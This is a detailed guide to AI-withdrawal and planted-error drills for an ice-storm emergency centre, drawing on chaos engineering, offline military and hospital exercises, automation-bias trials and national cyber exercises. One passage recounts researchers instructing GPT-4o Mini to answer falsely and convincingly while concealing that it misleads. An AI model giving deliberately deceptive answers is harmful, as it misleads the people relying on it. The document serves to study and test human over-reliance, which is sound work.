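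Engineers call the reach of an experiment its blast radius. Netflix's platform never let experiments affect more than 5 per cent of traffic in any one region. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter by people who ran such experiments, reports that some still spread to more users than planned and needed an emergency stop. In the ice-storm centre, the failure could spread to shelters waiting for translated notices. The organisers can start with one desk and one briefing written from old reports, then move to a full shift. Google's programme also started small, with safe tests that caused no disruption. Some were not very useful, but the tests persuaded teams to take part.

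Organisers should leave AI available for some tasks. Google exempts services from a test if it already knows they would fail, but still counts them as having failed. Similarly, if nobody at the centre can translate a shelter notice into Spanish without AI, the organisers can record that failure and leave the translation tool on, so Spanish speakers still get the notice.

If the centre wants to practise with real reports, a controller in another room can keep reading the AI summaries, pass on anything urgent the officers miss, and note each miss. The tool then still protects the public while the officers work without it. The controller can also use the summaries as a rough check on the officers' work, but has to compare any disagreement with the original reports because the AI may be wrong.

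Every exercise in Rensin's talk has a proctor, who decides when the team has struggled long enough and may call the absent colleague back. An emergency centre needs one named person with the same power, who is present throughout and has no other duties during the exercise. That person should also stop the inject if a real incident begins. Netflix's platform ran experiments only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, when engineers were at work, and never while Netflix was already moving traffic away from a troubled region.

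Ending a planned outage does not always bring the tool back. When Google once switched off a data centre, many of its machines would not come back online. Engineers took a night and a day to discover that the site had run out of network addresses to assign to them. Organisers should therefore rehearse restoring the summariser before they withdraw it. They should also confirm that the model's supporting components have come back, which according to ITPro include prompts, configuration data, the documents it uses and the keys that let it access other systems.

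The officers then have to type in the decisions they made on paper, or the next AI summary will omit them. They should feed the backlog of unread reports to the summariser gradually. Microsoft restored services in stages after fixing the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 because demand was still high, as ITWeb's *Why failover testing matters* explains. The summariser could take over new reports first and start on the backlog once it is keeping up.

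A DiRT exercise at Google produces about a thousand problems, which the organisers spend a couple of weeks sorting. They can close more than 80 per cent with little effort once the right team knows about them. Repeating the same inject is as important as making the repairs, because a repair can uncover another weakness. For example, Google could learn that its conference line was too small only after more than one person knew how to join it.

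### When participants use another AI tool

An officer who loses the summariser may paste the reports into a chatbot on a personal phone. If nobody notices, the organisers will credit the team with manual skill that it does not have. Something similar happened during the Microsoft 365 outage, when some users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant switched to other AI tools, according to ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. Emanuela Zaccone of the security company Sysdig told ITPro that such employees are not malicious, but have deadlines and reach for whatever is closest.

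Whether switching to another AI tool defeats the exercise depends on the failure the organisers are simulating. If one provider has failed, officers who switch to an approved second provider are following the plan. If a storm has cut the internet connection, no remote chatbot would be available, and using one invalidates the result. Participants need to know which rule applies, and the organisers can include it in the first notice of the outage, where it will look like an ordinary instruction from the duty manager.

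The centre's network staff can log connections to known AI services. They should start a few weeks before the exercise so that they know the usual level and can recognise a jump. The logs won't show phones that use mobile data, so observers also have to watch the desks. The organisers could collect the phones, but then the officers would lose a means of communication they would have in a real outage.

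Working notes are another clue to whether an officer worked without AI. An officer who has read 30 reports will usually have a rough list, some crossings-out and a reason for ranking the hospital above the blocked road. If a polished page appears three minutes after the reports arrive and its author has no notes, an observer should ask how it was written. This isn't proof, because a fast writer with a good memory might also produce such a page unaided.

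People may reveal more in a private conversation after a drill than any log does, provided they do not expect punishment. Google found that a department's willingness to take part in DiRT depended mainly on how it had handled earlier failures. Departments that had looked for someone to blame were generally reluctant.

Organisers should use invented reports wherever they can, because some of the people who switched tools in November put sensitive business data into the replacements. They should also treat a switch to another tool as a finding, because it shows that the centre's real fallback is an unapproved tool that it would lose in a wider outage. Exercise control can note the time, block access to the tool and continue.

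### Four drills without computers

Organisations outside the software industry have rehearsed losing all or most of their digital tools. Of the four drills below, two forced people to do their jobs by other means, and two mainly tested how leaders would manage the loss.

The **618th Air Operations Center**, a US Air Force centre in Illinois, plans and controls about 134 transport, refuelling and medical evacuation flights a day around the world. Air Force Times describes a 24-hour drill there one December, the first time the centre had simulated losing much of its communications equipment. At 6 a.m. the screens went blank and staff lost both their classified and unclassified networks. Landline telephones were among the few means of communication left.

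The electronic record of the day's missions disappeared first. The staff recovered most of what they needed from printouts and slides prepared for the daily briefing, which listed missions for the next 24 hours and beyond. They tracked flights on a whiteboard and phoned bases to ask what had taken off.

A less obvious problem appeared within a few hours. The centre often obtains permission for American aircraft to cross other countries' airspace, and some of the operations centres that might take over its work had no staff authorised to request it. At 1 p.m. a sergeant reported no major problems so far but expected trouble soon, because aircrews were about to wake up without the papers that gave their take-off times, weather, routes and permissions. A two-hour exercise would have ended well before this point.

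The centre protected its most important missions by exempting a "purple team", which kept its normal network access to manage them. The article covers the drill only into the afternoon, so it does not report how the recovery went. One general expected the recovery to be as difficult as handing the missions to other centres.

In May 2025 the Missouri Air National Guard's 139th Operations Group spent four days flying C-130 transport aircraft under a simulated cyberattack. Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack* reports that crews lost internet access for hours at a time on the first two days and completely on the last two. Crews also had to work without phones and satellite navigation.

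Routine coordination suffered first. Staff normally phone constantly to check an aircraft's fuel, maintenance and position, but now they sent runners with sticky notes up to half a mile across the base. This slowed everything down, and details such as take-off times could change as they passed from person to person. Staff drew missions on whiteboards and used satellite phones to get weather information from outside the affected area. Ground crews warned pilots of danger with smoke signals.

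The pilots had to navigate with a clock, a paper chart and landmarks. They had all learned this in training but had not done it for a long time. Captain Kyle Hutchison, who planned the exercise, called the experience eye-opening. Air traffic controllers did not take part, because civilian aircraft were flying nearby. The rest of the base also carried on as normal, which made cooperation with other offices one of the organisers' biggest difficulties.

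Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes a drill with 600 active participants and more than 40 command centres across six hospitals and other organisations. In the scenario, IT staff noticed suspicious activity and cut all internet connections. The drill appears to have simulated this loss for command centres without taking systems away from staff treating patients. Participants had more than four months to prepare, and they used the time to print telephone numbers and plan backup copies of patient records.

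Communication was the most common weakness. Staff at one hospital had trouble reaching doctors and proposed a list of their mobile numbers, while others asked for standard messages and more practice with walkie-talkies. The hardest decision came when leaders considered a third day without Epic, the electronic records system. By then, test results that doctors could not see would have accumulated, and outpatient clinic managers had to decide whether they could still see patients safely or should cancel appointments.

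University Health Network (UHN), a group of hospitals in Toronto, uses the term "Code Grey" for an emergency caused by a failure of its information systems. A real Code Grey on 9 January 2023 led UHN to change its response. To test the changes, nearly 50 leaders held a tabletop exercise. In the scenario, staff lost access to Epic, the electronic health record system, at 11 a.m. on a day when the hospitals were full. Nobody switched anything off, so the exercise could not show what would fail first on a ward or how nurses would improvise. UHN reports that the leaders concluded they should declare a Code Grey early, communicate regularly and keep to the agreed chain of command.

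These accounts identify weak points but do not measure fallback capacity, because none reports how much of the normal work people completed. In all of them, the first difficulties were mostly about reaching people and finding out who was allowed to decide.

### What changes when only the AI is missing

An offline drill is harsher than a withdrawal inject in most respects. If the ice-storm centre lost only its AI, the officers would still have their telephones, maps, email and every report, so they would not need runners or printed contact lists. Many software developers had this kind of outage on 2 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude failed. Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026) mentions jokes about engineers having to write code themselves again, which they could do because their other tools still worked.

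In some ways, though, losing only the AI is harder. When the screens went blank at the 618th, everyone knew at once and colleagues elsewhere could expect delays. If only the summariser stops, the director may still expect a complete briefing at three o'clock. The officers would also still receive 200 reports an hour, with no quick way to sort them, whereas a network failure cuts off much of the incoming information along with the tools for handling it.

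People also have to take over a different kind of work. The airmen with the whiteboard had lost a display, but they still knew which facts about a flight mattered. The summariser in the ice-storm centre selects which reports matter, and officers who have read only its summaries for two years may be out of practice at judging this themselves. The nearest parallel in the four drills is the Missouri pilots, who had relied on satellite navigation for years and had to recover their rusty navigation skills in flight. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody measured how well they navigated.

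Thoughtworks proposes a rough check for this kind of dependence: if developers' output halves as soon as an AI assistant fails, the organisation may have neglected its documentation and training. The drop could also occur simply because a good tool makes people faster and they have lost it. The organisation needs to know whether the remaining work is still sound and whether staff are slower than they were before they had the tool.

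Passing an offline drill is weak evidence that a centre could cope without AI, because officers might handle paper and walkie-talkies well and still rank the reports badly. Passing an exercise that withdraws only the AI is equally weak evidence that the centre could cope with a wider failure. The Microsoft 365 outage, which lasted just over 30 hours, disrupted email and Teams as well as Copilot, so people lost their AI assistant and some of the tools they would have used to work around its loss. A centre that can run two exercises should withdraw only the AI in the first, to see what it contributes, and combine its withdrawal with a communications failure in the second.

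The engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2011) argues that game days build confidence but do not impose the mental load of a real failure, in which engineers must make sense of an unfamiliar problem while it gets worse. Any planned test of people has the same limit. Officers who know that exercise control has removed the summariser do not have to work out what is wrong. Organisers can restore some of that difficulty by not telling officers the cause, but the officers will still know that their mistakes are not leaving anyone freezing in a shelter.

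### A hypothetical drill for a chemical plant

One detailed proposal describes an AI withdrawal exercise at a chemical plant, though it is a thought experiment and no plant has reported running it. Plants now generally use AI to recommend settings, sort alarms and predict faults on top of older control systems. Separate safety equipment shuts a process down if pressure or temperature moves outside safe limits, without relying on the AI. This gives operators a good defence against an explosion, but they may have lost the ability to keep the plant running steadily by hand.

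The proposal specifies when staff must act. The AI loses its authority to change settings, or goes off altogether, if any of three things happens:

- its data or behaviour goes wrong, for example because a sensor fails or its changes make the process swing back and forth;
- the process approaches the point at which the safety equipment would shut it down;
- operators see a conflict between its advice and what they observe, or security staff suspect tampering.

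The operator at the console can declare an AI emergency without waiting for specialists. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off, perhaps for one to three days, and whether to shut the process down. Security staff investigate the cause but cannot veto an urgent safety decision. This division of authority is more specific than that in any of the four drills, and Google's missing approvers are a good reason to decide in advance who may act.

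In an imagined tabletop exercise, an AI system has spent three years helping to run a distillation column, which separates liquids by heating them. It begins to recommend more aggressive settings. The process becomes unstable, alarms contradict one another, and security staff notice suspicious activity in the AI's software. Operators switch off the AI and its alarm sorting but leave the safety equipment on. They also lose the display that summarised how close the column was to its limits. Alarms flood in unsorted, newer staff do not know the normal manual settings, and one junior operator realises they have never run the column without the AI.

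In the proposal's imagined exercise, participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes and find that it could take considerably longer. The author invented this result, the most striking in the proposal, so it is not evidence that operators have lost their skills. It is a reasonable prediction that a real exercise could test by measuring how long operators take to reach safe manual control.

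The most useful part of the design for other organisations is how it brings the AI back. Engineers first find the cause of the failure, check the data and the model, and formally approve any changes. The AI then returns only as an adviser. Operators continue to run the column by hand and compare their decisions with its recommendations, while managers watch whether people can still correctly disagree with it. An emergency centre could similarly have officers write their own briefing for a few hours before they look at the restored AI summary.

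A plant should run these drills in a simulator before running them on a working column. O'Reilly's chapter on blast radius points out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps.

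## Leaving AI tools running but making their output wrong

When exercise control switches off the summariser in the ice-storm centre, the officers soon know they have to do its work by hand. They get no such signal from a false-output inject. If the summary puts the failing hospital in the wrong county, someone has to notice the mistake before anyone can work around it. The officers then have to decide whether to distrust only that line, every location in the day's summaries, or the whole tool. They write a briefing without the tool only after that, and by then a replacement generator may be on its way to the wrong place.

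Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Looks Fine to Me* that people can look for mistakes without finding them. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to write six small functions with an AI coding agent. Two of the agent's six answers were correct, two failed the checks supplied with the task, and two passed those checks but contained a defect. In one task, the code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

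The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. In 65 of them, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence of the defect. They understood that evidence in 30 attempts and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71 (39 per cent).

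After 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An officer's statement that they checked the summary is therefore weak evidence. Observers learn more by recording which lines the officer compared with which original reports.

### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test for over-reliance on AI at work. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that a person would solve more effectively alone. A reliance drill deliberately makes a real AI system perform worse to see whether its users over-rely on it.

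An officer who cannot read 200 reports an hour may do better with a summary that contains one small mistake than with no summary, in which case following it would not count as over-reliance. A drill can show that the officer accepted bad advice, but not how the officer would have done alone. To judge over-reliance, organisers need to know from earlier exercises how well officers perform without the tool, or plant an error serious enough that any competent person would have done better unaided.

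The simplest way to make an AI tool's output wrong is to edit it by hand. A doctor training medical students might change a language model's diagnosis, then see which students report the mistake. Organisers can also give the model a hidden instruction. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to answer falsely, explain itself briefly and convincingly, and give no hint that it was misleading the user. When they asked which disorder goes with a particular abnormal heart sound, the model answered a narrowed valve instead of a hole between two chambers of the heart, and gave a plausible reason. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

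Editing the output by hand takes longer, but the organisers know exactly what they changed. A model told to mislead may add mistakes nobody intended, so someone should read its output before participants see it.

The proposal has five steps, which the researchers illustrate with doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

| Step | What the organisers do | With the doctors' emails |
|---|---|---|
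| Decide how to impair the AI | Choose mistakes that are significant but not too obvious | Add a small medical error that could harm a patient |
| Assess the risk | Weigh realism against the chance of real harm | Prevent emails from leaving the system during the drill, and let doctors suspend it for urgent messages |
| Conduct the drill | Watch whether users follow the bad advice | Impair perhaps one email in a thousand, and flag any doctor who tries to send it |
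| Monitor collateral harm | Correct any consequences, watch morale and debrief users | Explain that the AI makes mistakes but can also spot illnesses that doctors overlook |
| Correct over-reliance | Begin with a warning, then move to training or changes in how people work | Tell the doctor immediately, and consider a course if many doctors miss errors |

Live drills are the most realistic because they interrupt normal work without warning. Hunter and colleagues would allow them only where investigators are confident they can stop a drill before it causes serious harm. They say investigators should be less confident where staff are short of time, where decisions are open-ended or irreversible, and where there are few fail-safes. They rule out live drills in nuclear command and control, where misleading an operator is always too dangerous, and for military staff who use AI to detect threats.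 Both groups would instead practise in a separate training environment. An emergency centre during a real ice storm has most of the same risk factors, so it should also plant errors only in simulations.

Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial of the drill but did not run it. About 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work without AI and a second with it. A third would have the same AI help, but would also receive wrong advice on one or two unscored questions and then learn how they had done. If the drill works, the third group should do better than the second on questions that students answer correctly without AI. If it makes students too suspicious, the third group's overall scores should be lower than the second's.

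No such trial appears to have been published since. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after three tasks. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. The feedback may have helped, but every participant received it, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

### A drill for broadcast engineers

Gleb Tsipursky, who proposed the stop-command test for network operators, describes a smaller exercise in TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*. It takes 40 minutes and needs one trainee and one senior engineer. They can talk it through or use test equipment that isn't connected to the live transmission.

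The trainee receives a mock event log, a diagram of the signal's path, an extract from the station's procedures and a polished incident report written by AI. The report contains one tempting diagnosis that the evidence does not support. For example, it might blame the master clock that keeps sound and pictures synchronised, even though the simulated equipment still shows a healthy clock signal and the first signal loss occurs further along the path.

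The senior engineer asks which three measurements would distinguish between the possible causes. For each action, the trainee has to say what they expect to observe and why it matters. Then the main system for playing programmes starts to fail. A backup is available, but nobody has checked that it holds the current playlist. The trainee must say who can order the switch and what to check first. Finally, the picture returns before anyone has confirmed that captions and emergency alerts work.

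The senior engineer scores the trainee on the quality of their evidence, their restraint, whether they escalate to the right people and how well they check the restored service. A trainee who says "I do not know yet" while narrowing down the fault scores higher than one who confidently recommends rebooting essential equipment. Afterwards, they record the false diagnosis, the observation that disproved it and a passage in the procedures that needs to be clearer. Another engineer then tries a different fault.

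Tsipursky reports no results. The design is cheap and safe, and it makes the trainee restore the service as well as reject the report. But asking for three measurements prompts the trainee to check, and nobody would give that prompt on an ordinary night shift. The drill is therefore a better test of whether engineers can investigate a doubtful report than of whether they would doubt it unprompted. An emergency centre could test both by giving two groups of officers the same false summary and original reports, then telling one group to check them and the other only to prepare the briefing.

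### What happens when people receive wrong advice

Doctors with training in AI still do worse when its advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The trial's registration, listed by the software company Veeva, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

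The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the result reflects doctors' own choices about using it.

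These scores cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. This estimate is rough because doctors who became suspicious might also have rejected good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better alone.

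In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what doctors thought before they saw any advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, because the AI made enough of its own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's advice, but also abandoned 23 right ones.

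Doctors who started with the right answer were far less likely to keep it when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of this difference.

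Studies of military personnel have found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from an earlier nine-country experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random.

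In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets did so 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

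Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. It covers 516 rounds, close to the roughly 524 expected if 236 cadets each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them.

"Black Box Warfare", a study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), provides clearer evidence of distrust. It tested a replica of a military AI targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and found strong evidence that they were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. People who distrust AI advice would do very well in an exercise that planted only errors, even if they couldn't spot the errors. Organisers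 need to include sound output as well, so that they can tell error detection from blanket distrust.

The cadets and dermatologists gave their own answers before they saw the AI's. Officers in the ice-storm centre read the summary first and may never form an independent view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. An exercise should show staff the AI's output at the same point as in their normal work, or it may make them look more independent than they are.

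### How obvious the error should be

A planted error is a fair test only if staff could find it with the information they have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes three relevant parts of monitoring: whether the right information is available, whether people detect the important cues, and how they interpret them. If the officers miss a wrong fuel figure because they cannot open the original reports, the fault is in the centre's systems rather than in their vigilance.

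The ice-storm organisers could plant several errors of different difficulty:

| Error in the summary | How an officer could catch it | What a miss would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A temperature of 35°C during the ice storm | Read the summary attentively | Officers are passing summaries on unread |
| The hospital in the wrong county | Compare the location with a map or the hospital's report | Officers are not checking locations |
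| Twelve hours of generator fuel instead of two | Open the hospital's report | Officers are not checking figures that determine urgent decisions |
| No mention of the hospital at all | Read a sample of the original reports | Officers look only at what the AI has selected |

The omission may be the most dangerous of these, because nothing in the summary looks wrong. It is also the hardest to study with the usual method, which is to give people bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert.

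Designers are also poor judges of how difficult a planted error will be. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in one task and 8 per cent in another, a gap that had not appeared in the pilot. A centre that planted only one error could get a similarly high or low result and misjudge its staff. Organisers should try each error on several people who will not take part, and plant more than one in the exercise.

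The false output should look like the tool's normal output. If the summariser normally links each statement to a report, the false statement needs a link too, preferably to a report that seems relevant but does not support it. Clearer presentation may not make the error easier to catch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an AI agent's work with a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

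### How often to plant errors

Experimenters plant errors frequently because they have only an hour or two with each participant. The table compares the error rates in four studies and the doctors' email example. The last column applies each rate to the ice-storm centre, which produces 48 summaries a day.

| Setting | Share of AI output that was wrong | Equivalent in the ice-storm centre |
|---|---|---|
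| Doctors in Pakistan, with planted errors | 50 per cent | 24 summaries a day |
| West Point cadets | About 50 per cent | 24 a day |
| Programmers, silent defects only | 33 per cent | 16 a day |
| Pathologists, with the AI's own errors | 2.3 per cent | About one a day |
| Proposed drill for doctors' emails | 0.1 per cent | One every three weeks |

The pathologists' figure comes from a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Of the 5,264 predictions shown to the pathologists, 120 were wrong, and accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 observations. The pathologists had far fewer opportunities to be misled than the doctors in Pakistan, so this does not show that they are more careful.

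The error rate also changes how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a thorough check of one summary takes ten minutes and always finds any mistake. If half of the summaries are wrong, an officer finds one error for every 20 minutes of checking on average, compared with one for every 167 hours or so if one in a thousand is wrong. An officer might reasonably check everything in the first case and only the most important lines in the second. A high score in an exercise full of errors is therefore poor evidence of how the same officer behaves in routine work, where errors are rare.

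Long experience with reliable systems also makes people less watchful. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research which found that people monitoring for rare signals detect fewer of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors by following automation when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

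Participants who see frequent errors can work out that they are being tested. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed a task in the first round, suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly in the second. The alertness that follows a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best.

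If organisers plant errors only rarely, they learn very slowly how well officers catch them. At one error per thousand summaries, the centre would need about seven months to plant ten. If officers caught seven of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 35 to 93 per cent. Organisers could get a more precise estimate by pooling results from several centres, but they would learn less about any one centre.

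A practical compromise is to measure skill and vigilance in separate exercises. A short session with many errors can show whether officers know how to check a summary and what they do when they find a mistake. To measure vigilance, organisers can plant one error late in a long exercise. An eight-hour shift has 16 summaries, so officers could receive 11 sound ones before the false one. The error rate is still much higher than a good tool should have, but officers get time to settle into their normal habits.

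### What to tell staff, and when to plant a pattern

A general warning that an AI tool can be wrong may have little effect. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that its abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong.

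Specific warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training each assessed six cases. ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

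A centre that uses such ratings should run the exercise with them, then again without them. The ratings depend on other AI models, which may fail in the same outage or process the same corrupted reports. If officers catch errors only when a red light appears, they have not shown that they can catch them without it.

For a first exercise, organisers can tell staff that planted errors will appear sometime in the next few months. To test more strictly whether staff notice errors, organisers can plant them during an exercise that staff believe is about something else, such as a communications failure. If a team misses every error, exercise control can reveal the problem at a fixed time so that the rest of the session still tests manual work.

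A single error can test whether officers notice it, but a pattern of errors also tests whether they work out how far the problem extends. Suppose two counties each have a town called Milton, and the summariser assigns every report from either town to the same county. An officer who corrects only the location of one hospital will miss the other errors. A better response would be to search the earlier summaries for other reports from Milton and warn crews that have already left. Officers who stop using the summariser completely may lose output that is still accurate, such as its count of closed roads.

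Consistent AI errors can seriously reduce users' accuracy even when the AI explains its output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier study in JAMA in which systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the models gave explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

### Deception, harm and lasting distrust

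Planting errors means deceiving colleagues about a tool their employer has asked them to use. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious if they think someone could trick them at any moment, and recommend monitoring their morale and mental health. They compare reliance drills with phishing simulations, in which employers send staff fake scam emails. Staff may feel more betrayed by a planted error in a tool they trust than by a fake email from a stranger.

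Managers can reduce the deception by explaining the programme in advance and asking staff or their representatives to agree to its rules. Staff would know that drills happen, who sees the results and how to suspend one, but not when the next will come. The announcement may make people more alert for the first few weeks, so organisers should wait before planting errors. They should give everyone involved a full explanation soon after the drill.

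The results should not become a disciplinary record. Hunter and colleagues would flag individuals who miss an error, first with a warning and then with a course if the problem continues. But someone who catches seven out of ten errors still has a 30 per cent chance of missing any given one. It makes sense to explain what happened after a single miss, and to look at the procedure or the software if several people miss the same error.

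Harm is a more serious objection because a planted error can spread. An officer might copy the wrong county into a message to a road crew, a log and a request for federal aid. In a simulation, none of these should reach anyone outside the exercise. If an organisation runs a live drill, it needs a barrier like the one in the doctors' email example, which stops the message after the user decides to send it. A manager can also schedule the drill to avoid emergencies.

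Someone should keep a list of every planted error, with the correct information beside it, and search for copies of the errors when the drill ends. The list also helps organisers recognise genuine AI mistakes. If an officer reports an error that isn't on the list, exercise control should treat it as real until someone has checked it. Staff should treat any error they find the same way, because people who know about the drills may otherwise dismiss a dangerous mistake as another test.

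Finally, a drill may leave people too suspicious of a useful tool. AI advice corrected nearly five times as many of the dermatologists' answers as it made wrong, so ignoring it altogether would have led to more mistakes. Hunter and colleagues also warn that users may switch to unmonitored AI tools from the internet to avoid the drills. They recommend a debrief to explain why unmonitored tools may be unreliable or insecure, and to discourage both blind trust in the approved tool and complete rejection of it.

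The debrief should separate the errors that organisers planted from the tool's own, and give the tool's real error rate if the centre knows it. Otherwise officers may remember that the summariser left out a hospital but forget that organisers had made it do so. Organisers can check for lasting distrust by comparing how often staff use the tool, and how often they reject its correct output, before the drill and a few weeks afterwards.

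## How national cyber exercises work and where the loss of AI fits

An emergency centre can switch off its own AI summariser, but it cannot test alone what would happen if agencies across the country lost the same AI provider at once. National cyber exercises suit this test because they already bring many organisations together to rehearse a shared failure. The two best-known models are very different. In the US exercise Cyber Storm, players respond from their own desks to messages about a simulated attack. In Locked Shields, run by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), teams defend simulated networks against live attacks.

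### Cyber Storm

The US government has run Cyber Storm since 2006, usually every two years, and Congress has authorised it as the National Cyber Exercise. The first edition had 500 participants. The eighth, in March 2022, had more than 2,000, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2023).

The ninth Cyber Storm exercise took about 18 months to plan, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). In December 2022, about 100 people met online to discuss the concept. Two larger meetings in 2023 developed the structure and scenario, and a third, in December, put the injects in order on the master scenario events list. A month before the exercise, planners met again to check the timing, the actions they expected from players, and any gaps in the scenario for particular organisations. CISA also held seminars and tabletop exercises to prepare participants.

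Play in the Cyber Storm IX exercise lasted three days in April 2024 and involved more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations. They took part from their normal workplaces, while about 100 planners gathered at CISA's headquarters in Virginia, according to CISA's *Prepared Together Cyber Storm IX Recap*. In the scenario, a group called the NS9 Snakes exploited badly configured cloud services, mainly at food and farming organisations. Deliveries to shops slowed and grocers could not process payments. Players followed the public's reaction on simulated news and social media. Those who needed help from their cloud provider could contact a simulation cell, where real employees of cloud companies answered.

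Evaluators drew on questionnaires, debriefs, observations made during play, and a "hotwash", a discussion held soon after an exercise ends. CISA published its report five months later, with eight findings and a list of recommendations for each.

Several findings would apply equally to an organisation that depends on an outside AI provider. Many customers were surprised by how little their cloud provider could see of their data and software during an incident. Most participants had not studied their service agreements in depth before the exercise, and some learned only during it how long it could take to recover a locked account and what documents they would need. Many organisations bought their cloud services through resellers, and some had no direct contact at the provider.

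Some organisations also discovered that their main method of communication did not work and that they had no backup on record. Others relied on new help desk staff or had no experienced person to lead the response. Players who reported an incident to the federal government heard nothing back, which gave them little reason to report the next one.

CISA refers only to "some" or "many" organisations and gives no figure for how much essential work any of them completed. The accounts of the offline drills also lack this figure.

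CISA has scheduled Cyber Storm X for autumn 2026. According to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026), 2,000 operators of critical infrastructure are expected to take part. The article mentions "AI risks" among the threats facing the country but does not mention taking AI tools away from players. No public account yet confirms that the exercise has taken place, so it is unknown whether the scenario includes the loss of AI.

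### Locked Shields

Locked Shields began in 2010 with 60 participants from four nations, according to SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025). By 2025 it had about 4,000 participants from 41 nations, and 450 planners and developers worked on it. The 17 blue teams had to protect more than 8,000 simulated systems.

In the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, each of 16 teams played a rapid reaction force sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally under attack. Over two days, the teams defended power grids, 5G networks, and satellite and battle management systems (CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). The organisers added an election system that year. Teams connected remotely from their own countries.

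Exercise control coordinates the red team's attacks, which test whether the defenders can keep their systems running, with other tasks that test how they handle international law, public communication, digital forensics and national decisions. A team might therefore have to repair a power grid's controls while its lawyers and press officers deal with the consequences of the attack.

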